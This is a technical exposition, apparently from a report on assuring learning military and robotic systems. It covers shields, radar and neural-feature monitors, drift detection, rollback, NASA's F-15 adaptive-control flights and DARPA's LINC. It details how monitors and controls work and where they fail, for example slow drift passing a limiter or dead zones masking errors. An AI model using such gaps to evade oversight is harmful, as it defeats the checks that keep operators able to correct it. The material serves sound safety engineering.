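A learning agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank and tries to use as little heating energy as possible. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, so its level, measured in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. Each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

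- **Opening the valve** commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which is acceptable, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield removes "open" above 93 litres.
- **Closing the valve** could cost 3 litres before the agent may open it again. From 4 litres the level could fall to 1, but from 3 the tank could run dry. The shield removes "close" below 4 litres.
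- **Leaving the valve closed** at 1 litre could empty the tank within a second, so the shield permits only "open".
- **Leaving the valve open** at 98 litres could fill the tank within a second, so the shield permits only "close".

For larger problems, a computer treats the task as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. It finds every state from which the environment could force a violation, and the shield removes any action that could lead to one of those states. Given the uncertainty in the model, the shield removes no more actions than necessary. The game for the tank has 602 states.

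The agent may learn to value opening the valve at 96 litres more highly, but "open" will still not be on the list at that level. As with Simplex, changes to the learned part do not affect the protection.

A wrong model can make the limit unsafe. If an engineer fits a larger pipe that delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, so the correct limit would now be 90. A monitor could detect the error after one second, because a rise of 3 litres is impossible under the old model. Closing the valve at once would then save the tank but break the three-second rule, so designers also need to decide which rules take priority once the model has failed.

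Engineers can instead place the shield after the agent, where it replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent must never collide, and the shield may replace its choice with a right turn. Alshiekh and colleagues noted that an agent trained this way may still prefer forbidden actions at the end of training, so the shield has to stay on during operation.

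The same reasoning improves the turret rule. If a round leaves the barrel 0.3 seconds after the command to fire, the shield has to check the turret at the moment of the command and also remove "rotate" from the allowed actions for the next 0.3 seconds, much as the tank's shield allows for three seconds of inflow.

### Radar monitors at TNO

Between the turret and the truck are decisions that a monitor can check only through indirect evidence. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, studied this problem for radars that adapt their own signal processing, waveforms and beams. Cox, Coutino and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems*, set out a series of questions for engineers. They first define the monitor's goal, the inputs and outputs of the component it watches, and the rule to check. They then ask:

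1. Can the monitor observe directly whether the component meets the rule?
2. If not, can it estimate this from something else?
3. If not, is there some observable sign that would show that the component has broken the rule?

If the answer to all three questions is no, engineers have to redesign the system to expose more data. For the turret rule, the answer to the first question is yes. For the lawfulness of a target, the answer to all three would probably be no, and exposing more data would not supply the missing judgement.

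In the TNO example, the rule requires at least 95% confidence that the radar's rate of false detections is no higher than 1.8%. The radar has no data on where the real targets are, so it cannot count its false detections. But real targets usually move smoothly, while false detections scatter almost at random. The monitor therefore predicts each position from the earlier ones and uses the size of the prediction error to estimate how likely the detection is to be real. It combines these estimates into a probability distribution for the rate of false detections.

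Cox and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated detections of one target, 8 of them false. The true false-detection rate of 0.8% was well within the limit, but the monitor needed about 800 detections to confirm this. A radar that could identify its false detections would have needed roughly 500, assuming four of those were false, so much of the delay occurs because errors are rare. The researchers acknowledged that a practical monitor would need a method that works with fewer detections.

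At one detection a second, collecting 800 detections takes over 13 minutes. If the radar changes its settings every minute, the result mixes a dozen configurations and may not describe any of them well. Assuming smooth motion is also risky in combat, because a swerving missile may look like a series of false detections and a decoy on a steady course may look real.

The monitor alerts the operator if the rate is too high or there is too little evidence to be confident, but it does not intervene. It stores the latest 20 time steps of inputs and outputs for engineers. Cox and colleagues also proposed using such monitors when a navy introduces new radar software. A new version can run silently if it only processes signals, but testing a new waveform requires transmitting it. They suggested switching to the new version for occasional bursts when the radar's work is not critical, or installing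 it first on ships in training.

### Why a good outcome does not prove a good decision

If a monitor cannot check a decision directly, testers may learn little by judging it from the result. Suppose a vehicle can take a road with a 30% chance of a mine strike or one with a 5% chance, and testers initially think its planner is equally likely to choose either. If the vehicle arrives safely, the probability that it took the dangerous road falls only from 50% to about 42%, because it would arrive safely by that road 70% of the time.

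In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) concluded that testers cannot establish dependable decision-making from mission results and external behaviour alone. Many repeated trials would distinguish a good planner from a bad one if conditions stayed the same, but testers cannot cover enough different conditions, so they also need to see how the system reached its decisions.

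Bad outcomes are also hard to interpret. An Uber test vehicle had recently killed a pedestrian, and early reports suggested that it had detected the person but taken no evasive action. Sparrow and colleagues listed four possible explanations, while stressing that they were speculative because the investigation was unfinished:

- The vehicle mistook the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.
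- It misjudged where the pedestrian was in relation to the road.
- It predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time.
- It recognised the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid frequent false alarms.

An independent obstacle detector might catch the first two errors. Catching the third would require checking the prediction. In the fourth case, the vehicle would have behaved as its designers intended, so a monitor that compared its behaviour with the design would find nothing wrong. Fixing the problem would require changing the design.

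A system can also make a bad decision when its information is true but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues distinguished this from having incorrect information, using the example of a vehicle that brakes based on measurements of its wheels' grip. Even if those measurements are accurate, the vehicle may brake badly on ice if it lacks data on the temperature or recent weather. A monitor that checked only for false information would miss this problem.

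The study found that no general theory exists for assessing the quality of decisions. Researchers could measure relevant factors in a particular scenario, but they could not extend the assessment to decisions in general. For a system that learns in the field, even a thorough assessment of its decisions in one setting therefore gives limited assurance about its decisions in another.

### Recording how the system decided

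*Cognitive instrumentation* is the measurement of the software's internal states. Haugh and colleagues compared it to measuring temperature or pressure inside a machine. Testers can use the measurements during development, or engineers can build them into a run-time monitor. According to the Department of Defense, the data may include sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision.

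Suppose a vehicle leaves a dirt track that happens to be mined. The action is right, but the records could show two very different reasons for it:

| Stage | Sound reason | Faulty reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Disturbed soil across the track | Smooth brown track |
| Reasoning | The soil probably hides a mine | Brown ground probably traps vehicles |
| Selection | The detour is safer than the mine | The detour is quicker than getting stuck |
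| Action | Leaves the track | Leaves the track |

A vehicle that turns for the faulty reason will also avoid safe tracks and may drive over a mine hidden in green grass. A tester who saw only the turn would count it as a success. A tester who has the record can edit the scene so that the soil looks undisturbed, run it through a copy of the software and check whether the vehicle would still turn. The Department of Defense recommends this general kind of experiment, in which testers change the conditions and observe the response.

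A neural network does not usually produce such a neat record. Haugh and colleagues noted that a complete description of its state would be too complex to understand, while too few measurements would not explain its behaviour. If the system reported its own reasons, testers would still have to verify those reports against its internal states.

A person reviewing the record needs the right amount of detail. Sparrow and colleagues described an experiment in which a planning agent recommended route changes to someone guiding a convoy of simulated robotic vehicles. People and the agent performed best together when the agent gave a reason for its recommendation, such as dense fog. When it also said how old its information was, people became overloaded and relied on the agent too much.

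In 2018, Haugh and colleagues called cognitive instrumentation essential. In a 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense still described it as an emerging solution for which "resources are lacking", and referred readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. The department also warned of high development costs, too much data to manage and measurements that may not explain an AI component's behaviour. The guidebook may not reflect classified work, but it suggests that an ordinary test team had few tools available.

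### Monitoring the internal states of a learned controller

Robotics researchers have since made progress. Much of their work concerns vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a monitor that can distinguish some bad decisions from misreadings.

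Each number inside such a network usually mixes parts of many quantities. MIND passes the numbers from one layer through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a list four times as long in which nearly every entry is zero. Training minimises

*(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)*

The first term keeps the information, and the second keeps most entries at zero. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. The researchers then matched features to a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time when the feature was active in new trials.

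If a robot closes its gripper short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether it misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND reports an early decision if "closing next" is active while "near the bowl" is not. Haugh and colleagues wanted instruments that could make this distinction between perception and selection.

A feature can be active during a decision without influencing it. To test for influence, the researchers held individual features at a high value while the robot acted. In the OpenVLA model, for 12 of 14 motion concepts, the arm then moved in the direction the feature was named for in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% without the change. In another model, π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. The feature still influenced the decision, but an engineer who used its name as a guide would steer the arm the wrong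 way.

MIND raises an alarm when the pattern of active features differs from the pattern in successful attempts. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used all of the layer's numbers without naming them.

The researchers had moved and rotated objects so that 30% of attempts failed. If only 1% failed, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about three to one, for the same reason as with the mine-detecting machine. The typical correct alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, which may be soon enough to stop a robot arm but not a weapon that has already fired.

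On a physical robot, the main version of MIND did not clearly perform better than chance. The best version the researchers had specified in advance caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first. Operators had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little evidence to detect.

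MIND detects failures much more reliably than it diagnoses them. It uses a language model to turn the active features into a short explanation, which identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and in 3 of 8 stove failures on the physical robot. An automatic response that depends on the diagnosis would therefore often be the wrong one.

Other monitors look for signs of trouble without identifying the cause. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a model's internal states to estimate how far it has got with its task, and detects departures from the expected progress. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a measure of how unusual the internal states are with a check on whether successive plans agree. For example, a robot may plan ten movements, carry out five and then plan again, so the last five movements of the old plan should roughly match the first five of the new one. Neither method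 needs examples of failure, which is useful when failures are dangerous or rare.

A robot's plan can be consistent but wrong, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds a second check to its consistency test. A separate vision-language model watches video of the robot and judges whether it is making progress. This might catch a robot that follows a consistent plan but does nothing useful. A vehicle that avoids brown ground would be harder to catch, because its plan is consistent and it keeps getting closer to its destination, even though it takes a worse route.

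Ahmed and colleagues tested models with fixed parameters. Online learning could make the feature names outdated, as it can with the calibration scores for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers would have to recheck the names after updates, using recorded scenes where they already know the positions of the gripper and the bowl.

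## Monitoring the learning process itself

The monitors described so far check what a system perceives or is about to do. A system that learns online also keeps updating its parameters, and a monitor can check those updates too. A harmful update may do no damage until the system meets a situation where the update changes its behavior, so catching it early leaves time to undo it. Unlike approval tests before a release, these checks have to run on board, sometimes many times a second.

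### Limits on how far the parameters move

The cheapest check limits movement. Write *θ₀* for the parameters that testers approved, *θ* for the current ones and *Δ* for a proposed update. The monitor allows the update only if

*size of Δ ≤ r, and size of (θ + Δ − θ₀) ≤ R*

The system needs both limits, because 100 updates of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1. Designers can also add a dead zone, which makes the learning procedure ignore errors below a threshold, so that sensor noise doesn't keep changing the parameters.

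These limits do not require knowing the right answers, but the distance that parameters move is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Suppose a vehicle avoids any ground that scores above 0.4, and gravel roads score 0.399. An update that adds 0.002 to that score makes the vehicle avoid every gravel road, while an update a hundred times larger may leave its behaviour unchanged if no score crosses the threshold.

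Small changes can have even larger effects in a control loop, where each action affects the next error. Suppose a steering controller measures the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane and, at each step, moves the vehicle back by *g* times that distance. The new error is (1 − *g*) times the old one. With *g* = 1.95, each correction overshoots, but the error shrinks by 5% per step, and an error of 1 metre falls below 8 centimetres after 50 steps. With *g* = 2.05, only about 5% higher, the error grows by 5% per step and exceeds 11 metres after 50 steps. A sensible engineer would not choose a value so close to the limit of 2, but a learning procedure could drift there, and delays in the machinery lower the limit.

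### Comparing the learner with a frozen copy

A monitor can measure changes in behaviour more directly by giving the same inputs to the learner and to a frozen copy of the approved version. If the two used to agree on 98 inputs in 100 and now agree on 80, the learner's behaviour has changed substantially. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, and learning is meant to produce some differences. A vehicle that has learned to drive in snow should handle snow differently from its summer-trained copy. As with approval tests, a fixed version is a better basis for comparison than the previous day's version, because small changes add up.

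Testing a system on stored cases with known answers can show whether a change has made it worse. The run-time monitor in the US Navy framework of Goodman and colleagues includes a set of test cases for detecting catastrophic forgetting. Operators can use such a set to find out before an emergency happens that a vehicle has lost the skills to handle one.

Stored cases can also help prevent forgetting through *replay*, in which the learning procedure mixes old examples with new ones. In the simplified example of the vehicle stuck on branches, one update raised the parameters for brown and for rough ground to 0.5, so a smooth dirt track also scored 0.5 and the vehicle avoided it. Suppose the procedure next replays a stored dirt track whose correct score is 0.1. The error is −0.4, and with the same step size of 0.5 the brown parameter falls by 0.2, to 0.3. The track now scores 0.3 and the vehicle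 will use it again, while branches still score 0.8. If the procedure keeps alternating between the two examples, the parameters approach 0.1 for brown and 0.9 for rough, which gives both kinds of ground the correct score.

Replay protects only the skills that the stored examples cover, so engineers should favour storing examples of rare emergencies over routine patrols. They also need to keep the test cases out of the replay store. Stored answers can become wrong. If the enemy starts mining dirt tracks, for example, replay will keep training the vehicle to treat them as safe.

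It is hard to decide how long to keep old examples. In Goodman and colleagues' experiments on rotated digits, replacing stored data quickly helped the system follow a slow change. Those trials measured accuracy on newly arriving images, but quick replacement also discards the examples that would protect older skills.

### Adding up small signs of drift

A single bad result proves little, so a *drift detector* accumulates evidence. Suppose a monitor groups a vehicle's decisions into batches and calculates the share that were wrong in each. Testers expect an error of 0.10. After each batch, the monitor updates a running total *C*, which starts at zero:

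*C = max(0, previous C + error − 0.15)*

It raises an alarm when *C* exceeds 0.5. The 0.15 is an allowance for ordinary variation. If forgetting raises the error to 0.30, the total grows by 0.15 per batch:

| Batch | *C* if the error stays at 0.10 | *C* if the error rises to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 (alarm) |

When the detector starts from zero, one bad batch triggers the alarm only if its error is above 0.65. Small changes take much longer to detect. A steady error of 0.16 triggers the alarm only on the 51st batch, and a steady error of 0.14 never triggers it. Engineers can reduce the allowance, but the detector will then react more to chance variation. In batches of 20 decisions, a vehicle with a true error of 0.10 will get at least four wrong about 13% of the time.

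An overall error rate, like a performance growth curve, can hide the loss of a rarely used skill. The system's handling of emergencies therefore needs its own detector, which can use the stored test cases.

### When the truth arrives late or never

To calculate the error, the monitor needs a record of which decisions were wrong. A vehicle that identifies a distant object as a civilian truck may never get close enough for its sensors to confirm this. If an analyst corrects the identification two days later, the alarm comes at least two days late, and the vehicle may have learned from many more mistakes by then.

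Some learned errors are hard to detect because the system avoids the situations that would reveal them. A vehicle that wrongly classifies ground as dangerous stays off it and never gets the evidence that would correct the error, whereas one that wrongly classifies ground as safe gets stuck, which exposes the mistake. A vehicle that has learned to avoid all brown ground could have a perfect record, because it would only drive on ground it had classified correctly. Engineers could make it try some of the ground it avoids, at least during training exercises.

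People can check a random sample of decisions when the vehicle returns or has a radio link. If they check 100 decisions and find 10 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 4% and 16%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a rise to 30% but not a rise to 12%. The reviewers must also be able to establish the right answer for each decision.

Other methods use substitutes for the error, such as growing disagreement with the frozen copy or falling confidence. Goodman and colleagues gave their monitor seven kinds of trust score. One measures how well a second network can rebuild the image, and another checks whether the most similar stored images have the label the classifier chose. But four of the seven come from the classifier's own output probabilities, so an update that makes the classifier wrongly confident could improve all four at once.

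Controllers for aircraft and boats can measure their errors much more easily than perception systems can. If a pilot asks for a roll rate of 20 degrees per second and the gyroscopes measure 12, the system can calculate the error almost immediately, and nobody has to label anything. This is probably one reason the best-documented trials of online learning in flight and at sea concern control rather than perception.

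### Freezing and rolling back

After an alarm, the system can freeze its parameters or roll back to an earlier version. Freezing is quick and keeps everything useful that the system has learned, but it also keeps what the system learned wrongly. Rolling back removes the faulty learning if the system has saved a version from before the fault began. The drift detector helps estimate when the fault began, because *C* starts to rise when errors become too frequent. In the example, the system would restore a version from before the first of the four bad batches. If ground truth arrives two days late, the saved versions have to go back more than two days.

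A rollback also has to deal with the data that caused the fault. If the vehicle restores its old parameters and then learns from the same examples again, it will probably acquire the same fault, whether the examples were misleading by accident or poisoned by an enemy. Neural Simplex limits the immediate danger differently, by updating the learned controller only while the backup controller is driving.

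Rolling back to earlier parameters can be dangerous when the machine itself has changed. If part of an aircraft's tail jams and the controller learns to compensate, restoring parameters learned on the undamaged aircraft would remove that compensation in flight.

### Stability conditions for adaptive control

Adaptive controllers adjust their own parameters to make a machine behave like a *reference model*, a mathematical description of how the machine should respond. Engineers try to choose a learning rule that they can prove is stable.

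A simple case shows how such a proof works. Let *e* be the difference between the machine's response and the reference model's. Suppose damage adds an unwanted push *θφ*, where *φ* is something the machine can measure, such as its speed, and *θ* is an unknown constant. The controller uses an estimate of that constant, *θ̂*, to cancel the push. The error then changes at the rate

*−a·e + (θ − θ̂)·φ*

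where *a* is positive and represents the correction that the machine makes without learning. The learning rule changes *θ̂* at the rate *γ·φ·e*, where *γ* sets the speed of learning. Now define

*V = ½e² + (θ − θ̂)² ÷ 2γ*

*V* is zero only when the machine follows the reference model and the estimate is correct. In its rate of change, the terms containing *θ − θ̂* cancel, leaving −*a·e*². *V* can therefore never increase, so neither the error nor the estimate can grow without limit. A function of this kind is called a Lyapunov function.

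A monitor cannot calculate *V* directly, because *V* includes the unknown *θ*, but it can check whether the measured error settles as the proof predicts. The proof assumes that the damage has the expected mathematical form and stays constant, and that the machine has enough control power to compensate. It also assumes that the correction acts without delay, and NASA's flights showed how much a delay can matter.

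### NASA's F-15 flights

In 2006, NASA tested neural networks that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15, to see whether a fighter's control system could relearn how to fly the aircraft after damage. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the tests. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and three small networks added corrections in roll, pitch and yaw. Each correction was a weighted sum of inputs, and the weights were the network's adjustable parameters. The learning rule could change the weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model.

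According to Tech Briefs, the project's engineers also developed confidence measures to select which in-flight estimates of the aircraft's characteristics were good enough for a network to learn from. The measures relied mainly on each estimate's uncertainty and on how strongly the aircraft was responding.

For the 2006 flights, engineers limited the size of the networks' weights and set dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft. A monitor called the floating limiter checked the networks' commands. It let a command move freely inside a window that slowly shifted to stay centred on it. If the command moved too fast and reached the edge of the window, the limiter restricted its rate of change. If the command stayed at the edge too long, or crossed a fixed outer boundary even briefly, the limiter disengaged the system. This design allowed a large, slow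 correction for a lopsided aircraft while stopping a sudden failure. It would also have allowed a slow, harmful drift until the drift reached the outer boundary.

The team wanted another onboard monitor to calculate the loads on the aircraft's structure, but the model needed too much memory. They ran the model in the control room instead and planned manoeuvres to stay within 70% of the design limit. A few loads on the ailerons reached 84%.

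The engineers used software to simulate two kinds of damage. One changed the movement of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, which made the aircraft less stable. The other froze the left stabilator, one half of the horizontal tail. With the stabilator frozen, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explained in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

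With the canard fault, learning generally improved control in pitch, although one pilot found sideways control worse. Results with the frozen stabilator were mixed. Two pilots flew in close formation and rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. These were their ratings for precise tracking:

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
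|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot B gave the ratings of 7 because the aircraft had begun to oscillate in roll. His corrections had become out of phase with the oscillation and were making it worse.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to the combination of two weights. One, in the pitch network, had reached 0.33, which reduced unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled the aircraft but distorted the roll response. The other, in the roll network, would have removed the distortion at −0.50, its limit, but it had stopped at −0.15. Both values were within their limits. In the flight with the stabilator 4 degrees from normal, the pitch weight was also fairly high, but the roll weight offset it and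 no oscillation occurred. Checking each weight separately could not have identified the harmful combination.

The roll weight had stopped changing because of a dead zone, a safeguard against harmful learning that makes the system ignore small errors. The roll errors were small enough to be ignored even during the oscillation, so the dead zone also blocked the correction. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommended a smaller dead zone but warned against making the system too sensitive. They found the problem after the flight by putting the recorded weights into a mathematical model, which a pilot could not have done during an emergency.

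In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues identified another cause of oscillation. The design had a Lyapunov proof that the weights and the tracking error would stay within bounds, but signals between the networks and the flight computer arrived four or five computing cycles (about 50 to 60 milliseconds) late. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay produced an error that learning could not remove, and one weight kept growing in response. The larger weight caused oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow faster. Such a proof is of little use to a pilot if the aircraft becomes hard to fly while the weights and error are still well within their bounds.

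The floating limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying, though it disengaged the system a few times during aggressive manoeuvres. The pilots' ratings are weaker evidence, because there were only two pilots and they were learning as well as the networks. Pilot A rated the same fault 5 on his first attempt and 3 on a later flight, both without help from the networks. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not practised on milder faults.

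Researchers also built monitors to measure how far to trust the learning. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann calculated a band around the network's output that should contain the correct value 95% of the time. In an F-15 simulation without damage, the band widened while the network adapted and narrowed as it settled. With a jammed control surface, the band became much wider, and when the aircraft was close to losing stability, the output also showed large waves. The monitor gives this warning without labeled data. However, the network is least certain just after damage, when the pilot may need its help most, so switching the network off whenever the band widens could defeat its purpose.

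*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes a detector that uses the size and duration of unfamiliar patterns to separate brief disturbances from real failures. The study reports that the detector filtered out brief disturbances and found failures in the F-15 system. It also describes monitors that use Lyapunov functions to track the controller's neural networks as they learn.

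NASA then redesigned the learner. Burken and colleagues removed the input that had made one weight grow, replaced the dead zones for each input with one per axis, slowed the learning and added a term that made the weights decay. They also changed the yaw controller. They reported that performance in later flights with control-surface failures was significantly better than with either the earlier networks or no learning.

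### DARPA's Learning Introspective Control programme

DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), a call for research proposals, describes the main recent military programme in this field. LINC is meant to help ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots cope with damage or modifications that their designers did not foresee. The system compares a machine's behaviour with a learned model of it, checks whether any difference threatens stability, and updates the control law if necessary.

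In its call, DARPA said that controllers that follow a reference model adapt slowly and cannot recognise a faulty sensor. If a speed sensor reads too low, for example, the controller will keep adding power to correct an error that does not exist. The stability proof does not cover this case because it assumes the measured error is real. DARPA therefore asked for systems that compare several sensors before deciding what has changed.

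Researchers tested their systems on small tracked Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories in 2023. *MAGIC-VFM* (2024) describes one exercise on a slippery wooden ramp with patches of carpet that made the tracks slip unequally. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) calls the tests successful but gives no failure rates. In one run, a robot with wind-damaged treads positioned its body like a sail so that the wind helped it up a slope, which DARPA presented as a pleasant surprise. A monitor that compared the robot with an approved version would probably have raised an alarm, and a person would have had to decide whether the new behaviour was clever or dangerous.

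Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a LINC system for boats. Researchers from the same organisations had already tested a related design on the Charles River. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) describes their boat, which combined a conventional controller with an adaptive term and a separate safety module. The module estimates how the boat's recent movement has differed from the reference model. It then calculates all the positions the boat might soon reach, and warns if any of them overlap with the shore or another vessel.

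Suppose the boat drifts sideways 0.2 m/s faster than the model predicts, give or take 0.05 m/s. In ten seconds the extra drift will carry it between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. If the drift could also change by up to 0.01 m/s each second, the range becomes 1 to 3 metres. The module would then not certify the next ten seconds if another vessel were 2.8 metres away in that direction. This is cautious, since the controller will probably reduce the drift as it adapts. But the calculation relies on an assumed maximum rate of change, which a sudden thruster failure could exceed.

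On the river, the adaptive controller reduced typical position errors by 45% to 81% compared with a standard controller that did not learn. Some of that improvement may come from the conventional controller underneath the adaptive term, which differed from the standard one.

Aurora and MIT held a larger demonstration in late 2025. A 1.5-metre boat had to keep its position beside a 5-metre boat, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea, while the team introduced wind, thruster failures and simulated suction between the hulls. In "AI-assisted" mode, the software compensated for these hazards while a person steered. In "AI-guided" mode, the person set the speed and position and the software steered. Aurora reported the time in a predefined safe zone, and Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, added the recovery figure for the assisted mode:

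| Control | Time in the safe zone | Reduction in recovery time after a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% |

Time outside the zone fell from 37% to 6% with AI guidance, a large improvement if it holds up. At 6%, the boat would still spend nearly four minutes of an hour-long transfer outside the zone. Aurora's account doesn't include the number of runs or operators, or how much the results varied, so nobody outside the project can judge how much of the difference was due to chance.

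The comparison also does not isolate the effect of learning, because the baseline was a person steering by hand. An ordinary autopilot with fixed parameters might have outperformed the person too. A fairer test would run the same software with learning on and off, as NASA did in the F-15. The published results measure how well the boat held its position, not whether a monitor could detect and reverse a harmful update. Aurora planned another demonstration for summer 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

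## When to intervene and what happens next

A monitor's output is only evidence that something may be wrong. Before a system enters service, its designers have to decide how much evidence justifies interrupting it and how to do so.

For a simple physical danger, the consequences of intervening too early or too late can be calculated. The vehicle in the earlier braking example needs 22.5 metres to stop. If its monitor orders braking whenever an obstacle is within 60 metres, the vehicle will often stop for things that the learned controller was about to steer around. These are *nuisance interventions*, which interrupt a system that was behaving acceptably. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 20 metres away, it will cause fewer nuisance interventions, but if the controller was not going to avoid the obstacle, the vehicle will hit it at 5 m/s.

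Whether missed detections or false alarms matter more depends on how disruptive the interruption is. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should almost never fail to detect a person in the way. False alarms matter less there because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. A fighter pilot has no similar alternative when a false alarm makes the aircraft pull up in the middle of a low-level attack.

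If a machine has several escape manoeuvres available, its monitor can wait until only one is left and then use it. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a popular approach for aircraft. Waiting keeps nuisance interventions rare, but leaves the machine with no alternative if the last manoeuvre fails.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad decisions but also flags 1% of good ones. In a million decisions, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. That is about 105 false alarms for each correct one, so a flagged decision has only a 0.94% chance of being bad.

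A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would be useless. If it made one such decision a second, it would get about 288 false alarms and 3 correct ones in eight hours. At two minutes per stop, the false alarms alone would keep it stationary for more than nine and a half hours.

Designers can improve these odds by requiring a second monitor to agree, or by requiring the alarm to persist over several checks. The table gives results for the same million decisions:

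| Rule for intervening | Bad decisions caught (of 100) | False alarms | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, one check | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Two monitors agree, with unrelated errors | 90 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Two monitors agree, with shared errors | 93 | 3,000 | 32 |
| Three checks in a row, with unrelated errors | 86 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Three checks in a row, with lasting errors | 86 | 2,500 | 29 |

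The row for shared errors assumes that the second monitor repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, as it might if both used the same camera. The last row assumes that a false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing at each further check. Lasting errors are common, because an odd shadow that confuses a monitor in one image will probably still be there a fifth of a second later. At five checks a second, waiting for two more takes 0.4 seconds, and the vehicle travels 6 metres in that time. Persistence can't help with a single irreversible act, such as firing, unless the system can delay the act while the monitor checks again.

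Graded responses make use of weak evidence without paying the full price of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is correct, and the intervention would prevent the harm, then designers should intervene when

*p × cost of the harm > (1 − p) × cost of a needless intervention*

Suppose a harmful decision counts as a loss of 10,000 units, a needless stop as a loss of 100 and needlessly slowing down as a loss of 5. Slowing down is then worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.05%, and stopping if it is above about 1%. After a single alarm, *p* is 0.94%, which justifies slowing down but not quite stopping. If a second monitor with unrelated errors agrees, *p* rises to 47% and the vehicle should stop. Assigning the losses is the hard part in practice, since one of them may be a person's life.

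If the system learns in the field until only one decision in 100,000 is bad, the same monitor will raise about 1,050 false alarms for each correct alarm. Operators may mistake this improvement in the system for a decline in the monitor. Unless designers revise the threshold, the monitor will interrupt the improved system as often as it did before.

### Six responses and what each requires

| Response | Example | What must be true for it to be safe |
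|---|---|---|
| Alert | Warn the operator that the vehicle's position is doubtful | Someone notices, understands and can act in time, and the system does no serious harm meanwhile |
| Restrict | Lower the speed limit or forbid firing | The actions that remain include a safe one |
| Correct | Replace hard acceleration with gentle braking | The monitor's data and model are accurate enough to show that the new action is safe |
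| Hand to a human | Give an operator the steering | The person is available, knows the situation, and has a working link and enough time |
| Switch to the backup | Brake to a stop or pull up | The machine is still in the recoverable set, and the backup does not depend on whatever failed |
| Abort | Abandon the mission or destroy a missile in flight | Ending the mission does less harm than continuing, including to people nearby |

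Each response also suits some faults better than others. Restricting speed gives a vehicle more time to correct a doubtful position, but it does little if the vehicle has chosen the wrong target. Correction works for a braking command because engineers can calculate a nearby safe value. But if the software has selected a civilian truck as a target, the nearest permitted alternative might be another truck, which the monitor may be no better able to judge.

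Stopping a machine can be dangerous in combat, although peacetime designs often assume it is safe. A vehicle that stops on a narrow road can block the convoy behind it and leave every vehicle exposed. An aircraft that circles while it waits for instructions may be within range of enemy missiles. Returning home can reveal the launch site, use up fuel or leave troops without the protection they expected. Holding fire is often the safest fallback for an attacking weapon, but if a defensive weapon holds fire, the incoming missile may get through.

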